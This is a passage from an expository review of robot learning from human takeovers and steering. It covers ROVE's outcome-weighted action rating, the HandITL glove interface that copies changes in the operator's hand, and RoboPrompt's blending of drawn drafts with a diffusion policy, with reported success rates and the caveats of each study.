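where V̂ is the return observed over the next few steps plus the estimated value of the state they led to. The term 1[V̂ < V] is 1 if the outcome was worse than expected and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, V settles on the average outcome. A higher τ gives more weight to good outcomes. If half of the attempts from some state return −100 and half return −300, the average is −200, but a τ of 0.9 gives a value of −120. A slow recovery then looks bad compared with the best ones in the data, and not just average. The policy learns to favour actions with an estimated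 advantage in the top 30%, whether a person or the robot chose them.

Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, ROVE raised the success rate from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, given the same kind of takeovers, ended up with lower success rates than the original policy on both tasks and often moved hesitantly, as its teachers had.

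It is less certain that separating the two stages matters. When the researchers moved the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to its beginning and kept the other settings the same, success at erasing fell from 65% to 50%. They ran 20 trials for each policy, so the difference is three trials.

ROVE rates actions by their outcomes, so repeating a mistake doesn't raise its rating. This is a sounder test than consistency, but like any task reward, it needs someone to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The data must also include better alternatives to the mistakes. If every operator makes the same unnecessary detour, the detour will look like the best way to do the task.

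### How much skill the controls demand

Some of what looks like an operator's lack of skill comes from the interface. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing a sensor glove who takes over a robot hand that is holding a drill. With ordinary teleoperation, the robot's fingers immediately copy the person's, so if the person's hand is open, the robot's hand opens and drops the drill. A learner would record a failed takeover, although the operator had not yet tried to do anything.

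Their system, HandITL, copies changes in the operator's hand instead of its position. If v is the vector from the wrist to a fingertip and t₀ is the moment of takeover, the robot looks for joint angles that make

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_person(t) − v_person(t₀)

for every finger. Until the operator moves, both sides are zero and the grip stays as it was. Extra terms help with pinching, keep the fingers from colliding and smooth the motion.

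| | Ordinary teleoperation | HandITL |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the hand command at takeover, bread clip | 0.0438 | 0.000068 |
| Jump in the hand command at takeover, drill | 0.0275 | 0.000265 |
| Failed grasps in 10 trials, sorting small parts | 8 | 1 |
| Average time, sorting small parts | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Gap between the two operators' times, sorting small parts | 18.0 s | 5.6 s |
| Gap between the two operators' times, picking up a drill | 6.7 s | 6.9 s |
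| Successful trigger presses in 10 trials, picking up a drill | 10 | 8 |

The jump at takeover fell by 99.8% with the bread clip and 99.0% with the drill, and failed grasps fell by 87.5% in the sorting task. In the sorting task, better controls also sped up the slower operator much more than the faster one, which is the most direct sign that an interface can reduce the effect of skill. But the gap between the operators' times did not shrink in the drill task, and people pressed the trigger slightly less reliably, apparently because they had to adjust to a different finger mapping without a sense of touch. With two operators and five trials each per task, both results could change with more people.

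Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, remove most of the steering. The user draws a line or marks a point on the robot's camera image, or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft of the next movement, a_draft, and the robot's ordinary policy refines it. Many policies generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. RoboPrompt gives the policy a mixture to start from:

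z = (1 − γ) · a_draft + γ · ε

where ε is random noise. If γ is 0, the robot follows the draft exactly, and if γ is 1, the policy acts alone. RoboPrompt raises γ each time the robot plans its next movement. The person's drawing therefore dominates at first, and the policy gradually takes over the details, such as lining up a slice of bread with a toaster slot. The researchers also adjust the noise so that control passes smoothly, because even a few steps of noise removal can change an action considerably.

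Six people who had never used RoboPrompt each steered a real robot through the bread task five times after a five-minute introduction. They got about as far with the task as experienced users and much further than the robot did alone. However, experienced users intervened less often because they could see failures coming and prevent them. RoboPrompt seems to have made up for the newcomers' lack of practice in controlling a robot, but not in predicting what it would do. The same people did not try ordinary remote controls, so the study can't show how much practice RoboPrompt saved them.

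Easier controls don't guarantee good training data. Even when a steered attempt succeeds, it may contain wobbles, repeated grasps and long detours. Zou and colleagues therefore keep only successful attempts with a low score on

S = D + w · max(0, T/T_expert − 1)

where D measures how much the attempt differs from the most similar expert demonstration, T is its length, T_expert is the median length of the demonstrations, and w is the weight of the penalty for slowness. An attempt that takes 50% longer than the median gets an extra 0.5w. After one round of training on 20 attempts, policies made more progress on all three test tasks with filtered attempts than with randomly chosen successful ones.

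This filter measures quality by resemblance to experts, which is safer than measuring it by a newcomer's own consistency. But expert demonstrations contain few recoveries. A user who retrieves a dropped slice of bread takes longer than the experts and does something they never showed, so the filter may discard one of the most useful corrections in the set.
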